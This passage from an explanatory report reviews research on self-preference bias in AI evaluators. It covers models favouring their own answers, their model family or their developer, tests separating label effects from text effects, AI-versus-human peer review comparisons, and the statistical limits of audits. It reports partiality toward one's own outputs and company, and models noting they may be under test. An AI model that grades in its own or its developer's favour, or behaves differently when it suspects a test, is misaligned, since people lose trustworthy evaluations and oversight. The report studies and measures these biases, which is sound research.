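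With this approach, the auditor can subtract the estimated *g* from the evaluator's scores for its own work and keep using the evaluator. But the approach depends heavily on the human scores. If they are noisy, the regression corrects only partly for quality and counts some of a better model's merit as bias. The human scores here were fairly noisy. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but because most answers were good, they would often have agreed by chance. On a measure that corrects for this, their agreement averaged only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with scores from unrelated AI models in place of the human ones, and the same evaluators still favoured themselves.

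A difference in taste can also look like self-preference. If an evaluator rates long answers more highly than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression will include that preference for length in *g*. The team added answer length to the regression and the estimates hardly changed, but an evaluator might favour many other features.

### Whether stronger models are fairer

Better models might also be more impartial. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Instead of paying people to score the answers, they had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each one out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

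Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The same model also compared equally good pairs in which neither answer was its own, with one answer in each pair designated in advance as the target:

self-preference = share of pairs in which it picked its own answer − share of other pairs in which it picked the target

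LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked itself in 74.1% of the pairs that included it and picked the target in 43.4% of the other pairs, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. The second share is below 50% because some verdicts change with the order of the pair.

To check that the models could judge at all, the team gave each one 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. These are the results for eight of the models:

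| Evaluator | Picked the clearly better answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | +22.6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | +15.2 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 85% | +3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 (earlier version) | 82% | +2.4 points |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 85% | −4.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | −22.9 points |

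Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Of the 13 that picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points and three fell in between. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its self-preference either. An organisation therefore can't assume that a capable model is a fair judge of its own work.

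The data don't really support the further suggestion in the paper's abstract that capability sometimes goes with more bias. The thirteen competent judges scored between 81% and 87% on 100 pairs each, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Comparisons within model families give conflicting results. DeepSeek's self-preference rose by 20 points from one version to a later one, while Meta's Llama models marked themselves down more as they got larger.

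Some of the individual figures may reflect how GPT-5 and Gemini score answers as much as how the models under test behave. The two scored the same answer 0.54 points apart on average, about twice the gap that the team treated as negligible. If both overrate Claude's style of answer, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right to pick the other one, and its figure of −22.9 reflects good judgment. Three people sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their grouping matched the automatic one for about 80% of pairs. That is respectable, since the team had chosen hard cases, but it leaves room for such errors.

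Subtracting the second share probably doesn't remove the effect of an evaluator's stylistic preferences, although Yang and colleagues say it does. For example, a preference for longer answers cancels out in pairs written by two other models, because the target is as likely to be the longer answer as the shorter one. But if the evaluator tends to write long answers, that preference doesn't cancel out in pairs that include its own answer.

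Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in four of the most biased models when the evaluator chose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the overall winner was whichever answer won on most of these criteria. Much of the average reduction came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 70%.

### Mistakes that only look like self-preference

A serious objection to all of this work is that a model that can't solve a problem often can't tell a right solution from a wrong one. If it votes for its own wrong answer, it may just be unable to tell which answer is right, and it might have voted for anyone's wrong answer. Chen and colleagues measured harmful self-preference on exactly the questions that the evaluator got wrong.

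Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to test this:

1. Take a question that the evaluator got wrong and a rival got right.
2. Have the evaluator compare the two answers in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to a vote for its own.
3. Find other models that also got this question wrong.
4. Replace the evaluator's wrong answer with one of theirs, keep the rival's right answer, and record the probability again.
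5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 12, but the evaluator answered 15 and another model answered 14. When the evaluator compares each wrong solution with the correct one, it gives its own a 60% chance of being better and the other model's a 55% chance. The older measure would put the evaluator's self-preference at 60%. The new measure puts it at 5 percentage points, because it subtracts the 55% that the evaluator would give a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

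The team reran the experiments from four earlier papers, including Chen's. The table shows five of the 11 evaluators tested on both maths and general knowledge.

| Evaluator | MATH500: vote for own wrong answer | MATH500: excess over others' wrong answers | MMLU: vote for own wrong answer | MMLU: excess over others' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% | −1.5 points | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
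| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | +1.4 points | 43.2% | +0.9 points |
| Average of all 11 | 39.4% | +2.0 points | 49.1% | +6.9 points |

On the maths problems the effect nearly disappeared. Seven of the 11 evaluators did not favour their own wrong answers over other models' (the paper's text gives five, but its detailed results list seven), and only two showed a clear excess. On MMLU, seven of the 11 still favoured themselves by more than chance would explain, which is surprising for a multiple-choice test. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in training to find certain ways of arguing persuasive, and that they both use and reward them.

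The team reports that, across all the experiments, confusion accounts for 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier work and that about half of the results lose statistical significance. The first figure is less damning than it sounds, because it is measured against the whole probability of an evaluator voting for its own wrong answer, which would be 50% even if the evaluator tossed a coin. Most of the 89.6% therefore shows that the older measure used the wrong baseline. The remaining self-preference can still be large. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own mistakes 20 points more than other models' mistakes, and an evaluator with that much bias should not grade comparisons that include its own work.

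The results are also compatible with larger models favouring themselves more. On MMLU, the excess for the five Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Written reasoning had looked promising in Chen's results, but under the new baseline its effect was inconsistent, and on MMLU it tended to raise self-preference.

The baseline is also imperfect because it matches answers on whether they lost to the rival, and one wrong answer can be much more convincing than another. If the other models' mistakes are cruder than the evaluator's, the evaluator will look biased when it is only responding to plausibility, and if they are subtler, real bias will be hidden. This may explain the odd result that GPT-4, when judging news summaries, favoured other models' inferior summaries over its own by about 20 points. The comparison summaries came from newer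 models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better. The problem seems smaller on the maths and multiple-choice questions. The team repeated the analysis using only models that had given the same wrong answer, then only models of similar ability, and got similar results with more uncertainty.

Strong models get few maths problems wrong, so the maths figures for the larger Qwen models rest on only 20 to 28 problems each. Qwen2.5-14B's figure of −2.8 points, from 28 problems, is therefore weak evidence that it has no self-preference.

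### Whether the fixed-answer measure escapes the objection

The objection still partly applies to the Stanford team's rank bias, because the calculation removes the quality of the answer but not the quality of the evaluator.

Suppose eight models have no self-preference, and only four of them know the subject of a given question. Those four write good answers and, as evaluators, put the four good answers in the top four places, for an average rank of 2.5. The other four write bad answers and, as evaluators, rank all eight answers at random, which gives every answer an average rank of 4.5.

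A knowledgeable model gives its own answer an average rank of 2.5. Among its seven outside evaluators, the three knowledgeable models also give the answer 2.5 and the four ignorant ones give it 4.5. The outside average is therefore 3.64, and the rank bias is +1.14. An ignorant model gives its own answer 4.5. The four knowledgeable outside evaluators give that answer 6.5 and the three ignorant ones give it 4.5, so the outside average is 5.64 and the rank bias is again +1.14.

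None of the eight models favours itself, yet all of them appear to, by almost as much as the 1.22 positions in the Stanford study. Finding apparent self-preference in every model on a panel is therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems.

Confusion of this kind can't explain the largest biases, though. An evaluator that ranks at random puts its own answer in the middle on average, at 4.5. The other evaluators put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at 4.7, so random errors by Sol would have left them about there, but Sol put them at 1.7. Without favouritism, Sol would have to be right about its own answers on most questions while most of the panel was wrong. That is possible, and the doctors' verdicts would show it, but it seems unlikely. Random errors are a much more plausible explanation for the Qwen results. Other evaluators placed those answers near the bottom, and random errors would move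 them towards the middle, which is the direction the two Qwen models moved them.

A combined test would deal with both problems. For each of the evaluator's own answers, the auditor finds an answer by another model that the rest of the panel ranked about equally, leaving out the evaluators that wrote the two answers. The auditor then calculates how far the evaluator departs from the panel on each:

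adjusted bias = evaluator's rank bias on its own answer − the same difference for the matched answer

In the imaginary panel this is zero, as it should be, because each evaluator treats its own answer exactly as it treats an equally good one. The test needs only the full set of rankings, with no new grading.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had evaluators check answers against lists of specific requirements. They suspected that a strong model's failures are subtler and harder for any evaluator to spot, and confirmed this for programming tasks. They then compared each evaluator's treatment of its own answers to health questions with its treatment of answers by models in the same third of a quality ranking, and separately compared items that were about equally hard to judge. Self-preference shrank in some cases but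 never disappeared. This is good evidence that difficulty in judging answers does not fully explain self-preference, although models in the same third of the ranking can still differ considerably in quality.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found contrary evidence. They argue that style and quality can't be separated in written text, so they had evaluators grade models' selections on a task with no correct answer. When the evaluators didn't know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared, and after adjustments for selection quality and evaluator strictness, they slightly favoured other models' selections. This suggests that blind self-preference depends on something in the writing. The results for written answers still matter, because AI evaluators mostly grade written answers.

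### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

The same confusion between favouritism and leniency arises outside the laboratory. Many researchers now use AI to help write papers, and many reviewers use it to help write reviews. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) asked whether AI-assisted reviewers are kinder to AI-assisted papers. They analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used a statistical detector to estimate how much of each text an AI had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

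The raw average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, looked suspicious at ICLR, the only one of the three that publishes all its rejected papers.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area did not change this difference.

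However, the AI-assisted papers tended to be weaker. They made up 6.2% of papers that a human reviewer had scored 3 or lower, but only 2.2% of those scored 8 or higher. AI-assisted reviews also gave weak papers of every kind scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but gave good papers scores that were hardly any higher. A reviewer who is lenient towards all weak papers will seem to favour any group that contains many of them.

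The team then held the paper fixed, much as the Stanford study held the answer fixed. For 10,945 papers with both human and AI-assisted reviews, they subtracted the human score from the AI-assisted score. The difference was 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for human-written papers. The extra favour for AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.10 points, down from 0.38, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.058). When the team also grouped these papers by quality, no group showed a significant difference.

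The mechanism is clearer in a test with reviews written entirely by GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, so the papers that people had scored lowest gained the most. In a sample of all ICLR 2025 submissions, AI-assisted papers gained 0.63 points more than human-written ones, but among accepted papers they gained 0.04 points less.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent favouritism entirely to general leniency towards weak papers. That explanation is convincing for most of the effect, but some favouritism may remain. A regression on papers of middling quality still showed extra favour of about half a point, and the fixed-paper comparison that contradicts it includes only 131 AI-assisted papers in that range. Any remaining favour may not strictly be self-preference, because the detector cannot identify which AI model helped to write a paper or a review, and a human reviewer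 was responsible for the final score.

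## Why removing names does not remove self-preference

In most of these experiments, nobody told the evaluators which answers were their own, and many favoured them anyway. An evaluator can react to a label that names the author or to the text itself. Deleting the label does not change the text, so an auditor needs to test for each reaction separately.

### A label test and a text test

We can write an evaluator's score for its own work as a sum:

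score = score the work deserves + text effect + label effect

Suppose a chatbot conversation deserves a 6 out of 10. The model that produced it gives it a 7 with no name attached and a 7.1 when the prompt names the author. The text effect is 1 point and the label effect is 0.1. An auditor who only adds and removes the label will report a bias of 0.1, because the undeserved point is in both scores and cancels out. A blind test would miss the opposite case, in which an evaluator grades anonymous work fairly and adds a point only when it sees its own name.

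Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, includes a label test for self-preference. Anthropic tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the card, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

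A shift of 0.2 points would matter only in close contests, so this is good evidence that the name "Claude" hardly affects the better models' judgments. But it doesn't show how they judge Claude's writing when the author isn't named.

In the Stanford study of medical answers, self-preference weakened slightly when the evaluators were shown who had written each answer, so the labels were not the source of the bias. If that small difference is real, perhaps the models have learned to limit their bias toward answers labeled as their own, but can't do so when the answers are anonymous.

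A label test also needs a control in which the label names another model, because simply adding a label can change a verdict, as it did in the earlier experiment with false labels.

### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation for the text effect is self-recognition, meaning that the model recognises its own text and favours it for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri object in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that this work did not compare the models' verdicts with human ones. The correlation also doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, since a distinctive style might make a model's text easier for it to recognise and separately lead it to favour that text.

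Evidence that models can recognise their own text is mixed. Hetzscholdt's *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (2026), an evidence review that ChatGPT wrote, cites one study that found self-recognition in some grading tasks and another that found no consistent sign of it.

Wataoka and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, which is that evaluators favour text they find predictable. A language model writes by choosing words it considers likely, so its own text usually looks predictable to it. The standard measure of this is perplexity:

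perplexity = 1 / (the probabilities of all the words, multiplied together)^(1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of words. Suppose a reply has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. If every word had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2.

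To separate the two explanations, an auditor can look for text that another model wrote but that is as predictable to the evaluator as its own. The evaluator should favour that text as much as its own if familiarity causes the bias, but should not favour it if self-recognition is the cause.

Wataoka and colleagues ran this comparison on Chatbot Arena conversations, where people had already voted for the better of two replies. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and counted how often each evaluator and the human voters chose a given reply. Most of the six evaluators favoured the more predictable reply, and four favoured it more strongly than people did. Those four favoured it to a similar degree whether it was their own or another model's.

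That is decent evidence for familiarity, but the six were weak open models from the early days of chatbots. The team later found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did, but it had no human votes on those models' own replies. The team had to leave GPT-4, which had by far the largest self-preference in the study, out of the analysis because it could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities.

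GPT-4's self-preference may also be smaller than the study suggests. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues measure the bias as the difference between these rates, 52 percentage points.

An evaluator with no bias can produce a figure like that. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and human voters pick the worse reply 10% of the time. They will vote for GPT-4 in 82 pairs and for the rival in 18, and half of those 18 votes will be mistakes. A perfect evaluator would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4 but only 9 of the 18 votes against it, a difference of 49 percentage points. People in the study preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of the pairs, so the example is plausible.

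Chae and colleagues found that blind self-preference disappeared when models graded selections instead of prose. Both explanations fit this finding, because a bare selection has no style to recognise or wording to predict.

### From one model to its family

If familiarity matters, an evaluator should also favour other models from the same developer, because they tend to share training data and methods. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four families of open models. An evaluator from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers.

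The team first shows how easily an auditor can mistake better answers for self-preference. The obvious measure is how much more an evaluator supports its own family's answers than everyone else's. The difference is 16 percentage points for Qwen and almost zero for Yi, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI. Qwen also had the best answers in the panel and Yi the worst, and across the four families this measure followed answer quality almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95).

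To fix this, Awuni and colleagues did what the Stanford team had done for single models. They kept the answers the same and compared the evaluators. In the table, "support" is the share of comparisons that a model family's answers won, counting half a win when swapping the order of the answers changed the winner.

| Family | Support from its own evaluator | Support from the other three | Difference |
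|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points |

(Llama's difference was calculated from unrounded figures.) All four families got more support from their own evaluator, by an average of 6.7 points. That margin is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots.

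This method has the same weakness as the Stanford rank bias, because an evaluator that can't tell good answers from bad will appear to favour a weak model from its own family. Yi's evaluator gave Yi's answers 49.7% support and the other families' an average of 50.1%, about what random choices would produce. Its apparent favour of 7.6 points may therefore come from an inability to judge the answers. The Gemma result is harder to explain this way, because random choices would move Gemma's support from 45.9% up towards 50%, but not past it to 54.3%.

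Awuni and colleagues also had people label some of the pairs without seeing which model wrote what. Adding these labels to the analysis did not shrink the family effect. However, this check is rough, because the two people whose labels the team kept agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

As a measure of familiarity, the team calculated how well the evaluator predicted the first 400 characters of each answer. The published averages correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the evaluator's own family and about 4 for the rest. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%.

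The regression doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Text from a related model is more predictable, but it may also share a way of arguing or a choice of examples, and the regression can't fully separate these effects. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge this and call the figure descriptive. A smaller family effect remained after the adjustment, so predictability, at least as they measured it, probably doesn't explain all of the bias.

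The evaluators were also poor by current standards. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for Gemma. The sizes in the table are therefore a weak guide to late-2026 models, but an auditor can use the same calculation on any panel in which every model family grades every other.

### When the work is about the developer

Sometimes auditors can't remove the name because it is part of the subject. An AI evaluator might have to grade an essay on OpenAI's business practices or compare bids from several AI suppliers.

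In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested how models discuss bad news about the companies that made them. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories. They used 25 prompt templates, including requests to judge whether an article was correct and how it reflected on the company. Other AI models scored how favourable each response was.

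Finke and Casper adjusted for how bad each story was and how favourable each model tended to be. Suppose favourability runs from 0 to 1. Company A's models score 0.50 on stories about A and 0.45 on the rest, while other companies' models score 0.40 on stories about A and 0.45 on the rest. A's models are 0.05 more favourable to A than to other companies, and the other models are 0.05 less favourable to A, so A's partiality is 0.10. A value of 1 would mean total praise for the model's own company and total condemnation of every other.

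| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect is clear for the top four companies and absent for the other three. For each of the four, the newest model was the least partial. That may be progress, but Finke and Casper point out that newer models may also be better at detecting tests. In at least 23 responses, Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested, for example with fabricated documents. The experiment cannot show whether the companies intended any of this.

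Anthropic's own tests point to a similar pattern. According to *Section 4a* of the system card summary, Claude Mythos Preview showed less self-serving bias than earlier models. The remaining bias was mostly reluctance to disparage Anthropic rather than loyalty to the model itself. A label test on transcripts would not detect this reluctance.

Finke and Casper also checked whether the evaluator models favoured responses from their own company. The evaluators were not told which model had written each response, and they showed no sign of this preference. Finke and Casper find this unsurprising, since a biased evaluator would have to work out who the author was. But if the bias comes from familiarity, an evaluator could favour its own company's responses without identifying the author, so the result is some evidence against a strong family preference in these models. The evidence is weak because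 the evaluators were rating how kind a text was to a company, which leaves less room for taste than rating how good it is.

Other evidence on developer favouritism is thinner. The review that Hetzscholdt published describes a study by Dubash and Friedler in which assistants ranked their own provider's models about 0.2 places higher than benchmarks predicted. It also describes a study by Conklin that found no systematic self-interest in 26 measurements on legal, reputational and commercial questions. Because these results are uneven, an organisation whose evaluator grades material about AI companies should test the evaluator on that task. Finke and Casper advise researchers to use AI systems from more than one company for such work, or to use no AI systems at all.

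### What each remedy leaves behind

A rubric of yes-or-no items leaves an evaluator less room for taste than a mark out of ten. The question "Does the answer tell the patient when to call a doctor?" has a right answer that doesn't depend on style. But Pombal, Rei and Martins still found self-preference in the rubric study described earlier, and Awuni and colleagues cite it as evidence of family preference. Many items still need judgment, such as "Is the explanation clear?", and a model can resolve doubtful cases in favor of its own answers. If the same model also wrote the rubric, the questions may reflect its preferences too.

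Choosing an evaluator from a family that has no work in the contest removes self-preference in the strict sense, but no such evaluator exists when every major family is competing. The operator can then use a panel with one evaluator from each family, so that each competitor is judged by one model from its own family. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. But a balanced panel benefits each competitor equally only if all the evaluators are equally biased, and in the same study Gemma's self-preference was more than twice Llama's.

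Using an evaluator from a different model family also does not remove a preference that all AI models share. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites work by Laurito and colleagues (2025) showing that AI models can prefer text written by other AI models to text written by people. If so, any AI evaluator may be biased when it compares AI text with human text.

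Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several evaluators and giving less weight to any for which the text is unusually predictable. This requires each evaluator's probability for every word, which many commercial services don't provide for submitted text. It could also lower the scores of good work, since clear writing and correct answers are often predictable.

The operator can instead have a model rewrite all the submissions in one style before grading. In theory, this changes the wording but not the content. People need to check samples of the rewrites blind, as with any other paired test. The rewriting model also has its own style, which an evaluator from the same family may favour. If every submission goes through the same rewrite, they should all benefit roughly equally. Rewriting can't remove a preference for the kinds of points that AI models tend to make.

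### Claude's reviews against human ones

King and Worthington, of Harvard University, combined several of these remedies in October 2026 to test whether an AI could review research papers better than people working under good conditions. The papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before they go to a journal. The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

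Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the instructions that the human reviewers had received, and once with a custom prompt and web search. To avoid self-preference, King and Worthington used an evaluator from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

The web-enabled Claude reviews beat the human reviews in 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that a chart in the paper appears, without explanation, to show 134 wins, but the difference hardly matters.

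GPT-5.5 made these comparisons without seeing the manuscripts, so it could have been rewarding reviews that only sounded well informed. In a later check described in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 also received the full paper, and the AI review still won at least 132 times.

A family preference of 7 or 8 points, like those in *Who Judges Matters*, could not turn an even contest into a result this lopsided, but a strong general preference for AI text might. King and Worthington therefore had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI style while keeping their arguments. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the rewritten reviews still won no comparisons. Their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10.

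The scores are more informative than the wins and losses. Human reviews trailed by almost three points on average, so they could have lost every time even if rewriting them in an AI style earned them a bonus. But a bonus should have raised their scores, and the scores didn't rise. This result would still be misleading if the rewriting had damaged the content about as much as the new style helped. Rewriting Claude's reviews in a human style would also test whether style affects the scores.

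When the two reviews had a similar number of words, Claude won all 44 comparisons. King and Worthington also had Claude and GPT swap roles as reviewer and evaluator, for 416 comparisons in all. 新智元 reports that the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model judged. This largely rules out a preference for one model family, but not a preference that Claude and GPT share.

### What the human judges add

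Only people can settle whether two AI models share a taste that humans don't. Three former journal editors each compared ten pairs of reviews and chose the AI-written one in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors were well blinded, since they did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI.

The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other (80%), but this is less remarkable than 新智元 suggests. If GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all ten pairs, its agreement with the editors is the share of their choices that also favored the AI review, which is 26 out of 30, or 87%. Any evaluator that always picked the AI review would have scored the same, even if it hadn't read the reviews.

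The 30 judgments also contain less information than 30 separate comparisons would, because they come from only ten pairs. An agreement rate of 80% means that the editors split on three pairs. One editor never chose a human review, so the four votes for human reviews must have been spread across those three pairs, with two votes in one pair and one in each of the others. The majority therefore preferred the AI review in nine of the ten pairs. That is a clear win for the AI, but a sample of ten is compatible with a true preference rate as low as about 55%.

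Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, rejects the verdicts of both GPT-5.5 and the editors. He argues that GPT-5.5 is a poor judge because AI models think alike, citing the finding by Baumann, Pei and colleagues that AI reviews resemble each other. He also considers the editors poor judges because they had not studied the papers as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't assess a review's scientific depth.

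His point about AI models is the strongest objection to the restyling test. If Claude and GPT-5.5 would raise the same criticisms of a paper, GPT-5.5 may judge Claude's criticisms to be the right ones however they are worded. Giving GPT-5.5 the manuscript doesn't help, since it would then read the paper much as Claude did. The editors' verdicts help because the editors are human. But the objection to the editors is also reasonable, since a confident and specific criticism looks good to someone who can't check it.

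King and Worthington's check of factual claims partly answers this. A model compared individual statements in the reviews with the manuscripts, without knowing who had written them, and marked a statement wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. The Claude reviews in this check were those written without web access. The model marked 57 of 1,039 assessments of Claude's claims as wrong (5.5%), against 152 of 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%). It also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had planted to test it. When people rechecked 90 of its verdicts, they disagreed with three, all of which had been unfair to Claude.

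Self-preference can have little effect on this check, because a paper either contains the robustness test that a reviewer calls missing or it doesn't. The check shows that Claude described the papers more accurately, but it can't show that Claude's criticisms were more important.

Erz (2026), who himself uses AI models to review his drafts, raises two further objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. The first is that an AI model chose the areas on which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and nobody checked those areas against ones chosen by people. If AI models value the same things, their shared preferences may have shaped the criteria as well as the judgments. The second is that he sees signs that the editors were working outside their own fields. Neither objection affects the count of factual errors.

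Heng Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not rate AI reviews as better than human ones, but the evidence he cites is mixed. Authors in a study by Lemberger and colleagues rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, while respondents to the AAAI-26 survey rated AI reviews higher on most criteria. Li replies that AAAI-26 authors did not have to answer the AI's comments one by one, whereas they would at a journal. A list of thirty criticisms may look thorough to an editor or GPT-5.5, since neither has to respond to it. Claude's custom prompt did include instructions to lead with the two or three most serious problems and not to pad the review.

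The researchers who wrote the 124 papers are best placed to judge, because they know the work, and rapidPeer already surveys them about the reviews they receive. King and Worthington could send each author both reviews, in the same style and with no names, and ask which one did more to improve the paper. Authors may prefer whichever review requires less work, as Li concedes, so it would be better to ask after they have finished revising.

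## What these audits cannot detect

An evaluator can pass every test described so far and still have serious faults. Some are too rare to turn up in a sample. Auditors miss others because they make the same mistakes as the evaluator, or because nobody thought to test for them.

### Rare faults

If an evaluator gets 1% of its verdicts wrong, an auditor who re-grades 200 randomly chosen items has a 13% chance (0.99^200) of finding no errors. The table shows how many items an auditor must re-grade to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

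| True error rate | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Drug-safety researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a side effect. They use a shortcut called the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. If none of *n* patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. The rule works because (1 − 3/*n*)^*n* is close to 5%.

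An audit that finds no errors in 300 items shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. If an exam board used that evaluator on 500,000 scripts, up to 5,000 grades could still be wrong. The 1% estimate applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule works for subgroups too. The limits are much looser, however. If only 40 of the 300 scripts came from pupils writing in a second language, a clean result for them would allow an error rate of up to 7.5%. The limit also assumes that the auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit for the full 300 scripts doubles to 2%.

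Auditors can find more errors by looking where errors are likely. Suppose 100 of an evaluator's 10,000 verdicts are wrong, and 60 of those errors are among the 1,000 verdicts that changed when the auditor repeated the grading. A random sample of 200 verdicts would contain about two errors, while a random sample of 200 from the 1,000 that changed would contain about 12.

The targeted sample cannot give the overall error rate. Twelve errors in 200 is 6%, six times the true figure, and the sample misses the 40 errors among the stable verdicts. The auditor could instead re-grade 150 unstable verdicts and 50 stable ones, and weight the results. But the 50 stable verdicts would probably contain no errors, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 6%, or 540 errors among the 9,000 stable verdicts.

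Targeting also requires some idea of where the errors are. If an evaluator always makes the same mistake about the same kind of essay, its verdicts on those essays will be stable and the auditor in this example will not pick them. Planting examples works better for a fault that somebody has already thought of, because the auditor can make as many as needed. The auditor can then measure how often the evaluator fails on such cases, but not how often such cases occur in real work.

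### Auditors who share the evaluator's mistakes

Re-grading thousands of items by hand is expensive, so an organisation may use a second AI model instead. Suppose the evaluator and the AI auditor each get 10% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the auditor will catch about 90% of the evaluator's errors.

Now suppose their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, on a scale where 0 means they overlap only by chance and 1 means they always coincide. If *p* is the error rate and *r* the correlation, then:

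share of items both get wrong = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

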